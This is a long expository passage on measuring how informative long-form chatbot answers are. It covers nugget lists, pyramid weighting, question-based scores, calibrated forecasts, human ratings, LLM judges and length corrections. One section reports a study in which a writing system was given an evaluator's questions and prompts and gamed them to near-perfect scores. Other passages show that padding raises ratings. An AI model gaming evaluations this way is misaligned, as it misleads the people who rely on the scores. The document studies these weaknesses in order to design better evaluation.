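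Suppose the list for the bridge question has one vital nugget, that bridge 5 is closed. The direct answer scores 1. The vague answer scores 0, and so does the wrong padded answer, whatever else it contains. If the correct padded answer runs to 300 characters, its precision is 1/3 and its score is 0.93. With β at 1, it would score 0.5. At TREC's setting, the answer would have to reach 2,700 characters before its score fell to 0.5. The organizers lowered β to 3 the next year, which would give the 300-character answer 0.83.

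The pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed in 2004 for judging summaries, expresses importance more finely than two labels can. Several people summarize the same material, and annotators match up the facts in their summaries. A fact's weight is the number of those summaries that contain it. A new summary's score is the total weight of its facts, divided by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of facts.

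If all four reference answers for the driver mention that bridge 5 is closed, two add that it reopens at noon, and one mentions a queue on bridge 6, these facts have weights of 4, 2 and 1. The direct answer gets 4 points out of a possible 4. The padded answer also gets 4 points, but its score is 0.57 because an answer with ten facts could have earned all 7. This penalty is much larger than TREC's.

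### Letting a model write the list

Assessors need about two and a half hours to write the nuggets for one query by hand. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, handed the work to GPT-4o for TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems search a document collection and write an answer from what they find. In their tool, AutoNuggetizer, the model reads the relevant documents and repeatedly updates a list of up to 30 nuggets, each at most 12 words long. It labels them vital or okay, and the tool keeps the top 20. The model then decides whether each answer contains each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is

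V_strict = vital nuggets fully contained in the answer / all vital nuggets.

This formula has no length allowance, although the track limited answers to 400 words. It also doesn't penalize false statements. An answer that lists all eight bridges as closed scores 1 because it contains the vital nugget, so a nugget score needs a separate check on truth. TREC checks whether the cited documents support each sentence.

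Pradeep and colleagues compared the automatic rankings with human ones, using NIST assessors' scores for 45 sets of system answers to 56 queries. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the 36 queries where the assessors had edited a list drafted by the model, τ was 0.887, which means the rankings agreed on 94% of the pairs of systems if ties are ignored. For the other 20, where the assessors had written their own lists, τ was 0.727, or 86% of the pairs. Part of the difference comes from the smaller number of queries, since τ was 0.826 on a subset of 20 edited queries.

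Agreement was much weaker within a single query, where the average τ ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, equivalent to agreement on 68% to 77% of pairs. Keeping the edited lists and automating only the matching raised the average τ from 0.49 to 0.66. AutoNuggetizer is therefore a reasonable way to rank systems over many queries but a poor way to judge one answer, as Pradeep and colleagues acknowledge.

The size of the score is less dependable than the ranking. With the edited lists in 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors, judging a nugget fully present in 27.2% of cases when they did so in 35.6%. But *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 systems that both the assessors and GPT-4.1 scored on the same edited nuggets, and GPT-4.1 scored every one higher than the assessors did. The system that the assessors ranked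 first got 0.39 from them and 0.48 from GPT-4.1.

In 2026 the gap reversed again for at least one system. Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, report that assessors found 46.1% of the vital nuggets in their answers, while the automatic method found 7.7%. A nugget score therefore means little unless the reader knows whether human assessors or an automatic method did the matching.

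The 2025 track also moved closer to counting questions. Its requests were several sentences long, and a model split each one into simpler topics, with human checks. In one example, somebody interested in the social impact of sport asked about athletes' pay, inclusion, business and equipment. A topic counted as covered if the answer fully contained at least one nugget about it. The best hand-scored system covered 70% of the topics, compared with 39% of the vital nuggets. This measure is lenient, because one fact about athletes' pay covers that whole topic.

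The sports example also shows that trivial truths can get onto a list. Its nuggets include "Sports foster social cohesion and community identity" and a statement, labeled vital, that athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial. Few people who ask about sport's effect on society would learn much from either. AutoNuggetizer's instructions call for interesting nuggets, but no step tests whether the reader already knows them. Nobody asks about trivial truths when the questions are ones people actually have, but a list drawn from web pages may also include whatever those pages tend to repeat.

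### Weighting by importance or by agreement

*Beyond Precision*, by Nazanin Jafari, James Allan and Mohit Iyyer, builds its list in a similar way but gives each fact a graded weight. The evaluator retrieves documents for the question, extracts facts from them and merges duplicates. A language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, r, and for salience, s, meaning how central it is to the topic. The weight is

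importance = α(r − 1)/4 + β(s − 1)/4,

where α and β set the balance between the two ratings. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total importance of all the facts on the list.

With α and β both at 1, as in the main version, a fact rated 5 on both scales has a weight of 2, and one rated 3 for relevance and 2 for salience has a weight of 0.75. If these are the only two facts, an answer that covers just the first has a weighted recall of 73%, instead of the 50% it would have with equal weights. A fact rated 1 on both scales has a weight of 0. Many trivial truths should never be extracted at all, because the extraction instructions tell the model to avoid general statements that apply to many things.

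Jafari and colleagues tested six models on three sets of prompts, first with equal weights. Recall was 3% to 11% for biographies, 4% to 9% for LongForm, and 30% to 44% for LongFact, which has prompts on 38 topics. They conclude that models are much better at precision than at recall. The results for biographies and LongForm fit that conclusion, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

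The precision figures also raise doubts about whether the reference lists are complete. The best precision for biographies was 14%, and the judge classed most claims as unsupported rather than contradicted by the evidence. Some of those claims were surely invented, but others may have been true and missing from the retrieved pages. If so, the reference lists, which come from the same pages, are missing those facts too.

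When facts were weighted by importance, the models did relatively well at including the most important ones and worse at covering everything relevant. That is encouraging for a reader with one pressing question. But the result depends on a language model's importance ratings, which nobody compared with human ones.

*MAD-Fact* adapts the pyramid method by having GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus each write a reference answer, in place of human summarizers. A fact gets a weight of 4 if it appears in all three answers, 3 if it appears in two, and 2 if it appears in only one. The evaluator computes weighted precision and recall, then combines them. On LongFact, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest precision of nine models, 90.8%, but the lowest recall, 24.9%, and came last. GPT-4-Turbo came first, with 87.7% precision and 44.5% recall.

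Two people rated answers to 50 of the questions, and their ratings correlated with the weighted score at 0.701. The reported p-value of 0.036 is what nine data points would give, so the correlation was probably computed on average scores for the nine models. A correlation between averages is little evidence of how well the method ranks two answers to the same question.

Agreement among models is also a doubtful guide to what readers need. People who write short summaries have little room for the obvious, so a fact that all of them include is probably important. Chatbots without a length limit often open with background. If all three reference answers mention that the city has eight bridges, the pyramid gives this trivial fact the highest weight, while a fact that only one answer includes, such as the reopening at noon, gets the lowest.

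### Testing a reader who sees only the answer

The judge in *Beyond Precision* has to decide whether an answer covers a fact by imagining a careful reader who has only the answer's claims. Other scores come from an explicit version of this test, in which a reader is given the answer and asked questions, and the replies are marked.

This approach began with news summaries. In 2019, Matan Eyal, Tal Baumel and Michael Elhadad introduced APES, which blanks out names in a human-written summary to make questions. A question-answering program reads a machine-written summary of the same article and tries to fill the blanks. The summary's score is the share of blanks the program fills correctly, so a fluent summary that leaves out who did what scores badly.

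APES needs a human-written summary for every article. QuestEval, which Thomas Scialom and colleagues published in 2021, generates its questions automatically instead. To measure recall, it draws questions from the article, weights them by importance and looks for the answers in the summary. To measure precision, it draws questions from the summary and looks for the answers in the article.

When an evaluator draws questions from the answer being scored, the answer can earn credit for any true detail it contains, however trivial. In the bridge example, the wrong padded answer would generate ten questions, perhaps including "How many bridges does the city have?" The evidence confirms nine of the ten replies, so precision is 90%, the same as when the evaluator counted claims. QuestEval's recall score protects against this padding because its questions come from the source article. But the article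 contains trivial details too, so the weights have to favor the questions that matter.

EXAM, by David Sander and Laura Dietz (2021), takes its questions from a source independent of both texts. It gives a program a generated article on a school subject, then has the program answer multiple-choice questions from a textbook on that subject. These questions were already written to test what a student should know, and the article earns credit only by helping the program answer them. Most queries, however, have no textbook to supply the questions.

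RUBRIC (Farzi and Dietz, 2024) removed this restriction. A language model writes questions for the query, and another grades from 0 to 5 how well a passage answers each one. The method is easy to apply because it needs no answer key, but confident errors can score well. The false statement "Bridge 4 is closed" answers "Which bridge is closed?" as completely as the true answer does, and the grader has only its own knowledge to tell them apart.

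With fixed questions and an answer key, an evaluator can also find out why an answer falls short. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) prepared five questions on each of 600 Wikipedia topics. Sixteen models answered each question separately, then gave one long answer to a request that combined all five. An automated judge compared the answers with the key and agreed with a human annotator on 94.8% of the long answers.

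Almost all the models were more accurate on the separate questions than in the long answers, where accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. When a model gets a fact right when asked about it separately but not in the long answer, it evidently has the knowledge and fails to use it. Factual precision can't detect this failure when the model omits the fact, because omissions don't lower the score.

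### Scoring the reader's forecasts

Marking replies right or wrong ignores how sure the reader is. A driver who is 51% confident in bridge 5 gets the same mark as one who is 99% confident, although the two drivers might plan differently. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), Neil Band and colleagues had the reader give probabilities instead. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts, so that things readers consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

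Calibration alone is too weak a goal, because a driver who gives each bridge a probability of 1/8 is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing. Band and colleagues therefore trained with a reward based on the logarithm of the probability the reader gives to the correct answer, which rises only if the text moves the reader toward that answer. The writing model gets a broader request and writes a paragraph, which a simulated reader then uses to forecast the answer to a related question that the writing model hasn't seen.

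They first taught the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to include phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance of," and then trained it with this reward. In automated and human evaluations, the model was better calibrated than versions tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. Its calibration also improved on scientific and biomedical questions and on biographies, none of which were in its training.

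The bridge example shows why such phrases are worth including. Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time but always sounds certain, and the driver trusts it 99%. The driver gains only 0.15 bits on average, because each error loses so many bits. If the chatbot adds that it is 70% sure and the driver believes this, the average gain from the same guess is 1.28 bits, as in the earlier example, which is more than eight times as much.

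The following table scores the four answers on two questions: which bridge is closed, and whether the driver can cross bridge 3. The driver trusts any answer 90%, as before, and replies with whatever seems most likely. The last column adds up the gains in log probability over a driver who has read nothing.

| Answer | Which bridge is closed? | Can the driver cross bridge 3? | Average correct replies | Gain in bits |
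|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answer | right 1 time in 8 | right | 1.125 | 0 |
| Direct | right | right | 2 | 3.02 |
| Padded | right | right | 2 | 3.02 |
| Wrong padded | wrong | right | 1 | −2.96 |
| Vague | right 1 time in 4 | right | 1.25 | 1.00 |

Both columns rank the wrong padded answer last, below giving no answer. None of the claim-counting scores in earlier tables did this. The forecasts separate the answers more clearly because they reflect how badly the wrong answer misleads the driver.

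The value of an answer now depends on the question. For the second question alone, the direct answer gains 0.17 bits and the vague one 0.16, so a driver who only wants to cross bridge 3 does almost equally well with either. Even the wrong answer gains 0.17 bits, because the error doesn't affect that driver's route.

The total for the direct answer, 3.02 bits, is slightly more than the 2.85 bits it provides about the closure, because the two questions overlap and the sum counts some information twice. Whoever writes the list can therefore change an answer's score by asking about one fact in several ways.

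### What the reader knew beforehand

In the table, the driver answers the second question correctly without reading anything, since seven of the eight bridges are open. A test made entirely of such questions would be badly misleading. If the evaluator asks about each bridge, a driver who has read nothing and always says "open" gets seven out of eight. A driver who reads the direct answer gets eight. One who reads the wrong padded answer gets six, which still looks like a respectable score at 75%, even though the driver would have done better without reading it.

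The remedy is to test the same reader without the text and report the difference:

gain = score with the answer − score without it.

This matters even more when the reader is a language model, because it has been trained on so much text. A model can output Einstein's birth date even when given a blank page, so a biography that omits the date scores as well as one that includes it. Training can also hide errors, if the model outputs the correct date when the text gives a wrong one.

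Evaluators can also remove questions that can be answered without the text. *MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2026) applied this idea to questions about pictures. Four language models tried to answer 432,817 questions without seeing the pictures, and the researchers dropped every question that at least one model got right, leaving 157,586. Human checkers judged that 11% of a small sample of the remaining questions could still be answered without the picture.

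With a baseline, a text gets no credit for telling the reader what it already knows. If the reader is a strong model, an excellent introduction to Einstein's life could score zero, although a schoolchild would learn a lot from it. Asking about events after the model's training avoids this problem for news but not for established knowledge. A weaker reader model leaves more room for improvement, but it may miss things in the text that a person would understand.

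### Making length cost something

Padding neither raises nor lowers a score that counts only settled questions, as the equal scores for the direct and padded answers show. When a writer is unsure what is on the list, adding more facts can only help. TREC's 2026 track allowed 1,024 words per answer, and the system that Irankhah and colleagues entered used 996 on average. They acknowledge that its method can produce a list of facts with weak transitions.

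Longer answers don't always cover much more. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, entered seven systems in the same track. The one with the best coverage averaged 834 words, about 100 fewer than the system with the longest answers. In *Beyond Precision*, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims on LongFact for every fact on the reference list and reached a recall of 44.4%. GPT-4o mini made 5.2 and reached 42.6%, with a precision ten points higher. A score based on recall alone would still rank Gemini's longer answers higher.

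One solution is TREC's old length allowance. Another is nugget density, the number of nuggets covered divided by the number of sentences. The direct answer has a density of 1 and the padded answer 0.1. Density shouldn't be the only measure, because it favors one good sentence over a thorough answer and encourages writers to pack several facts into each sentence.

*MAVIS* reports both completeness and relevance. Completeness is the share of necessary facts the answer covers. For relevance, a judge gives each sentence 1, 0.5 or 0 for how well it addresses the question, and the score is the average. If the judge gives each of the nine trivial truths 0.5, the padded answer has a completeness of 1 and a relevance of 0.55. Reporting them separately lets users of the scores decide how to weigh one against the other, which is sensible when some readers want a full explanation and others need a quick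 answer.

The necessary facts in *MAVIS* came from people's answers on Reddit, and annotators found that 14.3% of the facts in a sample were irrelevant to the question. Removing irrelevant facts matters because other answers would otherwise get credit for including them.

### Questions that the writer knows or can guess

*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a writing system gains from seeing its test in advance, much as a student who has seen the exam can do well without learning the subject. The study used 19 report requests. For each one, TREC assessors had written 10 to 20 questions with answers, without help from a language model. The system, Crucible, normally guesses what a report should cover, finds matching passages and writes a sentence for each.

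When Dietz and colleagues gave Crucible the assessors' questions instead, its nugget recall rose by 44% to 59%. They then let it run the evaluator's own prompts and discard any sentence that failed. Recall, density, relevance and citation support all reached 0.97 to 0.99. When the team compared an optimized report with an ordinary one, they couldn't agree on which had more relevant facts, although one member found the optimized report's citations more trustworthy. The near-perfect scores evidently didn't make the difference between the two reports obvious, though a single pair is weak evidence.

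Writing to the questions is fine if the list contains everything the reader needs. But a list of 15 questions is usually a sample of what readers might want to know, and the score is useful only if performance on the sample reflects performance on the rest. It may not if the writer knows the sample, because they can then neglect everything else.

Keeping the questions secret restores some of this protection. Dietz and colleagues recommend blinded evaluation, in which developers submit their systems or outputs without seeing the nuggets or prompts. They cite TREC Auto-Judge, a task for testing automated judges, as an example. Band and colleagues' training method also hides the question from the writer. An evaluator can go further by drawing new questions for every test.

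A system can guess the questions on a list even when the list is secret. Crucible, without access to the list, correctly guessed a question about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a particular plaintiff. Guessing is easier when a language model wrote the official list, as in AutoNuggetizer, because a similar model can write a similar list. Most of the systems that Zendel and colleagues entered in 2026 include a planning step that works out what an answer should cover. One that lists up to eight requirements before it writes tied for the highest vital coverage in the first of the track's two batches, at 0.892. Planning probably improves the answers, since people also write better when they first consider what the reader needs, but it becomes a problem when the planner and the evaluator miss the same things.

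Assessors can also prefer an answer with lower coverage. In the first batch, assessors who judged answers as a whole preferred a system built on the open model GLM-5 to a GPT-5.6 system from the same team, although the GLM-5 system had lower automated coverage. In the second batch, assessors whose guidelines directed them to nuggets preferred the GPT-5.6 system. Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026) try to combine coverage and preference by extracting nuggets from the differences between winning and losing answers, so that the nugget list reflects what made one answer better than another.

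## Asking people, or models in their place, which answer informs more

The main reason to ask people directly is that assessors may prefer an answer with fewer nuggets because it explains them better or wastes less of their time, and a nugget list records neither quality. An answer is meant to be useful to somebody, so a person's verdict measures its usefulness more directly than a count of claims, bits or settled questions. The other methods also depend on human choices, such as Core's list of assumed claims or the synopsis in GEM-S, and people's reactions are a natural check on those choices.

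People can also recognize padding that no rule covers. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) quotes a generated biography whose full text is "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work." Both claims are true, so its factual precision is 100%. A reader can see that the sentence is uninformative even if no one has listed "was born" as an obvious claim.

### Ratings, votes and expert assessment

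The simplest design is a rating scale. TruthfulQA's yes-or-no label for informativeness is a two-point scale, and the fine-tuning study used three points. Its researchers had Mistral-7B write biographies, deleted the claims that a classifier labeled false based on the model's internal state, and trained the model on the rest. Factual precision rose from 29.6% to 76.6%, but the average biography shrank from 63 claims to about 10. To check whether the shorter biographies were worth reading, the researchers had two annotators rate how informative one biography was for each of 100 people, ignoring whether it was true.

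A biography scored 0 if it was a refusal or offered nothing beyond the trivial, as in the Wentzel example. It scored 1 if it was vague or disfluent and left gaps a reader would want filled, and 2 if it was a solid answer with many details. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

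The annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.79. If the three scores were equally common, chance agreement would be 1/3, and this kappa would mean that the annotators gave the same score 86% of the time. That is high for a judgment of quality, although 17 of the 100 biographies were refusals, which scored 0 by definition and were easy to agree on.

Both annotators gave at least a 1 to 71% of the other 83 biographies, and a 2 to 37%. For each of the remaining 29%, at least one annotator thought the biography contained nothing but trivia, which the rise in precision doesn't reflect.

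This scale equates informativeness with detail, which suits biographies better than the bridge question. "Bridge 5 is closed" might score only 1, although the driver needs nothing more. A detailed but made-up answer could score 2 because the annotators ignored whether answers were true.

Pairwise preference avoids having to define a scale. On Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, a user sends a request to two anonymous models and votes for the better answer. The site turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and sets

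P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B)).

A model whose strength is 1 higher than its opponent's should win 73% of the votes.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard whose users vote during ordinary conversations. They compare an answer from the model they were already using with one from another model, and can also vote that both are good or both are bad. The voters are real users asking their own questions, but a vote doesn't show whether the winning answer was more informative, clearer or just better formatted.

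Experts can judge long texts that most voters couldn't. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) collected 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews written for NeurIPS 2022, a machine-learning conference. Evaluators had both the review and the paper. They rated the review's overall quality on a 7-point scale, then the reviewer's understanding of the paper and the review's coverage, substantiation and constructiveness on 5-point scales.

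When two evaluators had both rated the same two reviews, they put them in opposite orders 28% to 32% of the time, leaving out ties. Random scores would give 50%. Goldberg and colleagues also fitted a model in which each score is the sum of three parts:

score = quality of the review + leniency of the evaluator + noise.

Among evaluators who had no other connection to the paper, the variance in leniency was 0.44 times the variance in quality, and the variance in noise was 1.47 times. Quality therefore explains 1 / (1 + 0.44 + 1.47), or 34%, of the variance in a single score. Averaging the scores of five evaluators would raise this to 72%, but it would not reduce a bias they all share.

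Choosing the intended reader as the evaluator can make ratings less reliable. Peer reviews are partly meant to help a paper's authors, but authors rated reviews that recommended acceptance 1.41 points higher than reviews that recommended rejection. The comparison used 418 pairs of reviews, matched so that both were similar in length and other evaluators had rated them about equally, so the authors were probably responding to the favorable recommendation.

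### Ten reviews with useless text added

Goldberg and colleagues also ran a randomized experiment on padding. For each of ten papers, they took one review and wrote a longer version that added no new assessment. They turned section headings into opening sentences, repeated the summary in other sections, wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers and pasted in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 to 755 words.

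The 458 evaluators had all served as reviewers or meta-reviewers (who oversee the reviewing of several papers) at the same conference, but none had handled the paper under review. Each saw one review, either the original or the padded version at random, and didn't know the experiment was about length. About 23 people rated each version.

| Rating | Scale | Increase from padding |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 7 points | 0.56 |
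| Coverage | 5 points | 0.83 |
| Constructiveness | 5 points | 0.37 |
| Substantiation | 5 points | 0.31 |
| Understanding | 5 points | 0.25 |

The average overall score was 3.73 for the originals and 4.29 for the padded versions. If we pick one rating of each version of a review at random and split ties evenly, the padded version wins 64% of the time (95% confidence interval 60% to 69%). In the three-part model, review quality has an estimated standard deviation of 0.76 points. Adding useless text therefore raised the score about as much as a real improvement of three-quarters of a standard deviation, which would lift an average review above roughly 77% of the others.

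This seriously weakens the claim that people notice padding, because the evaluators were experts with the paper in front of them and the padding was crude. Scores for coverage rose the most, perhaps because a longer text looks as if it covers everything. Padding affected meta-reviewers less than ordinary reviewers, with increases of 0.39 and 0.58 points respectively, but the difference could be due to chance.

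However, the experiment doesn't rule out that people can detect padding. Nobody saw both versions, and a direct comparison might have made the useless sentences obvious. The ratings had no consequences for anyone, so some volunteers may have skimmed. Padding made of sentences like "Cars cannot cross a closed bridge" might also fool fewer people than padding that looks normal in a peer review.

Length is often a reasonable sign of quality. *On the peer review reports* (2023) found that papers with longer referee reports tend to receive more citations. Someone rating reviews in a hurry could do fairly well by favoring long ones, as long as nobody pads them to get a better rating.

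### Length in readers' votes

In Scale AI's data, answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals win 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter win 20% of the time. These are ordinary votes rather than an experiment, so the longer answers may have won because they contained more of what people wanted.

Users also favored answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that users may associate the wait with more careful thought, but acknowledges that some unmeasured difference between the answers could be the cause. If the suggestion is right, users vote on signs of effort as well as on an answer's content.

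Still, many readers don't simply pick the longer text, since a fifth of the votes in these lopsided comparisons went to the much shorter answer. Scale AI doesn't break this result down by type of question. Readers might often prefer brevity for requests like the driver's and rarely for requests to explain a war, and the overall win rate wouldn't show the difference.

### Automated judges and two kinds of length

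Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use a language model as an automated judge to compare the answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five such models on 400 comparisons that people had already labeled. With a simple prompt, the judges agreed with the human label 58% to 66% of the time. The best combination of model and prompt reached 71%, with a kappa of 0.55. Judges and people could choose either answer or a tie, so this is well above chance, but much of the remaining disagreement could come from consistent biases in the judges.

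One of these is a preference for length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 Guardian science articles and four judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. But a longer summary has room for more facts, and the study has no human ratings, so these wins could be partly deserved.

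Soumik built two sets of answer pairs to separate filler from information. In the first set, of 50 pairs, a model had expanded an answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. In the second, of 25 pairs, a program had cut a full answer to about 40% of its length. A judge choosing the more informative answer should pick the longer one only in the second set.

All five judges preferred the complete answer to the truncated one in 88% to 100% of the second set. They differed on the filler. Soumik subtracted the share of pairs in which a judge chose the short original from the share in which it chose the padded version:

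| Judge | Net preference for filler |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Three of the judges rewarded text that told the reader nothing new, so their accuracy on complete answers doesn't prove that they judge content. Claude slightly preferred brevity, by a net six pairs out of 50, and GPT-4o by two, so neither preference is firmly established. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the filler, and judges may react differently to filler written by people or other models. Developers have since replaced all five models with newer ones, but the differences between the judges are a good reason to test any judge before relying on it.

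Other recent measurements also differ by model and task. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models as judges of spoken answers and found that when people had rated two answers as equal, every model favored the longer one. This bias hardly changed the ranking of the systems that produced the answers, because such ties were only about a fifth of the data.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which developers use to score answers during training, on school math problems. Four of the five picked the correct solution more often when it was the concise one. One of the four was accurate 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. The fifth model had the opposite bias, with 49.5% accuracy when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose.

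Even a judge that rewards information instead of length can go wrong if it doesn't check the facts. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) studied judges of answers to questions about images. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of the pairs, but their accuracy fell to just above chance when the researchers raised that share to 50%. Such a judge might well choose the wrong, padded answer about the bridges because that answer is full of detail.

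### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 requests with baseline answers from GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge. Its designers did not originally correct for length because people in their data showed a similar bias toward longer answers. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could gain a lot by making their models wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore tried to estimate what a model's win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

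They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts for each model:

log-odds of winning = θ + φ · tanh(d / s) + ψγ.

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d is the difference in length, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so the first few hundred extra words matter more than the next few hundred. The last term allows for some requests being harder for the baseline than others, where γ is the request's difficulty and ψ is its effect on this model's chances.

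Dubois and colleagues compute the length-controlled win rate by setting d to zero, which removes the middle term, and averaging the predicted probability of winning over all 805 requests. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, with θ and ψ at 0, but the judge's choices favor longer answers, with φ at 1. If the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, it wins 68% of the time, and removing the length term lowers that to 50%.

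To test the correction, they asked GPT-4 Turbo for concise or detailed answers and compared these with its standard ones.

| Instruction | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| Standard | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

The benefit of asking for more detail almost disappears. The concise answers still lose, and the table doesn't show whether this is because they left out something useful or because the regression removed only part of the judge's bias.

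The correction also brought the ranking closer to human votes, raising its rank correlation with the Arena leaderboard from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favored length more than Arena's voters did, although the improvement falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from each model. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's by the same amount, tanh(d / s) is constant. The verdicts then determine only the sum θ + φ tanh(d / s), not how much of the model's success is due to length. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this.

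Very short answers cause a related problem. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the regression attributed the losses to length, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

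Researchers still treated the method as a standard remedy in 2026. Soumik and *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) both list it among the known corrections for length. The latter also introduces a test of needless length on requests that call for a brief answer. Similar regressions now also adjust rankings that are based on human votes.

### Style control on Arena

Arena's version dates from August 2024, when LMSYS (2024), the organization then behind the site, announced it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain that they add style terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

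log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

The four z terms compare the two answers' lengths and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, Li and colleagues divide the difference by the total, (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B), then put the result on the same scale as the other terms. Twenty extra tokens therefore matter more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens (a ratio of 0.33) than when they have 500 and 520 (0.02). The controlled ranking uses only the β values.

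Length had by far the largest effect of the four. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Scale AI found similar shifts with its own version a year later. Controlling for length moved Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tends to write long answers, from fifth place to tenth.

Unlike AlpacaEval, which estimates a separate effect of length for each model, Arena uses the same γ values for all of them. A model that always writes long answers is therefore less of a problem, because votes on other models help estimate the effect of length. This assumes that extra length has the same effect whichever model writes the answer.

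Arena has since extended the method with *sentiment control*, which also adjusts for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard returned to a ranking without style control by default in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena added corrections for two other biases to several leaderboards, including a tendency to favor the answer on the left in one type of comparison. The style-controlled text ranking was still in use in 2026. A user, andreferretti, reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that the public data lacked a recent model, and Arena's staff updated it.

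### Where the corrections fail

Both methods remove the average effect of length, whatever caused it. If long answers often win because they contain more information, the length term includes part of the effect of that information, and removing the term removes that part too. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of a worked explanation that makes an answer both longer and better.

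Suppose three chatbots tell the driver that bridge 5 is closed. The first says nothing more. The second adds that the bridge reopens at noon, and beats the first in 70% of votes. The third instead adds an equally long trivial truth, and beats the first in 60% of votes because some voters like length. If this much extra length adds 0.6 to the log-odds of winning across all votes on the site, the correction subtracts 0.6 from the log-odds of both the second and the third beating the first.

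| Extra sentence | Raw win rate | After style control | After removing only the effect of filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopening time | 70% | 56% | 61% |
| Trivial truth | 60% | 45% | 50% |

The last column subtracts 0.41, the gain in log-odds from the trivial truth alone. The standard correction subtracts more because, in other votes, extra length often brought useful information. It therefore removes some of the credit the second chatbot earned by telling the driver when the bridge reopens.

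Estimating the last column in practice would require experiments like Goldberg and colleagues', in which only the filler changes. Li and colleagues said they hoped to run randomized trials on length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes another attempt to separate the two effects, by dividing an answer's success into a part that doesn't depend on length and a part due to its "information mass." That work concluded that long answers win mainly because they carry more information. If so, correcting for length removes a good deal of legitimate credit. But the method measures information by conditional entropy, the average surprisal of text given its context, so it can give credit for obscure facts, as Core does.

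Corrections for length also don't penalize padding that doesn't make an answer longer. "The city has eight bridges" and "Bridge 5 is closed today" both have five words, so the length term is zero and the comparison depends on whether the judge notices that the first is useless. The same is true if a chatbot replaces "and reopens at noon" with "and opened in 1931."

Formatting can also increase a judge's preference for an answer without adding information. Soumik gave judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. On 30 such pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Arena's correction covers some of these features, but AlpacaEval's covers only length.

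Even when the correction works perfectly, it doesn't penalize padding. If the padded answer about the bridges is as good as the direct one apart from its length, the corrected win rate is 50%. The method assumes that users want to compare answers as if they were equally long, which Dubois and colleagues list as one of its limitations.

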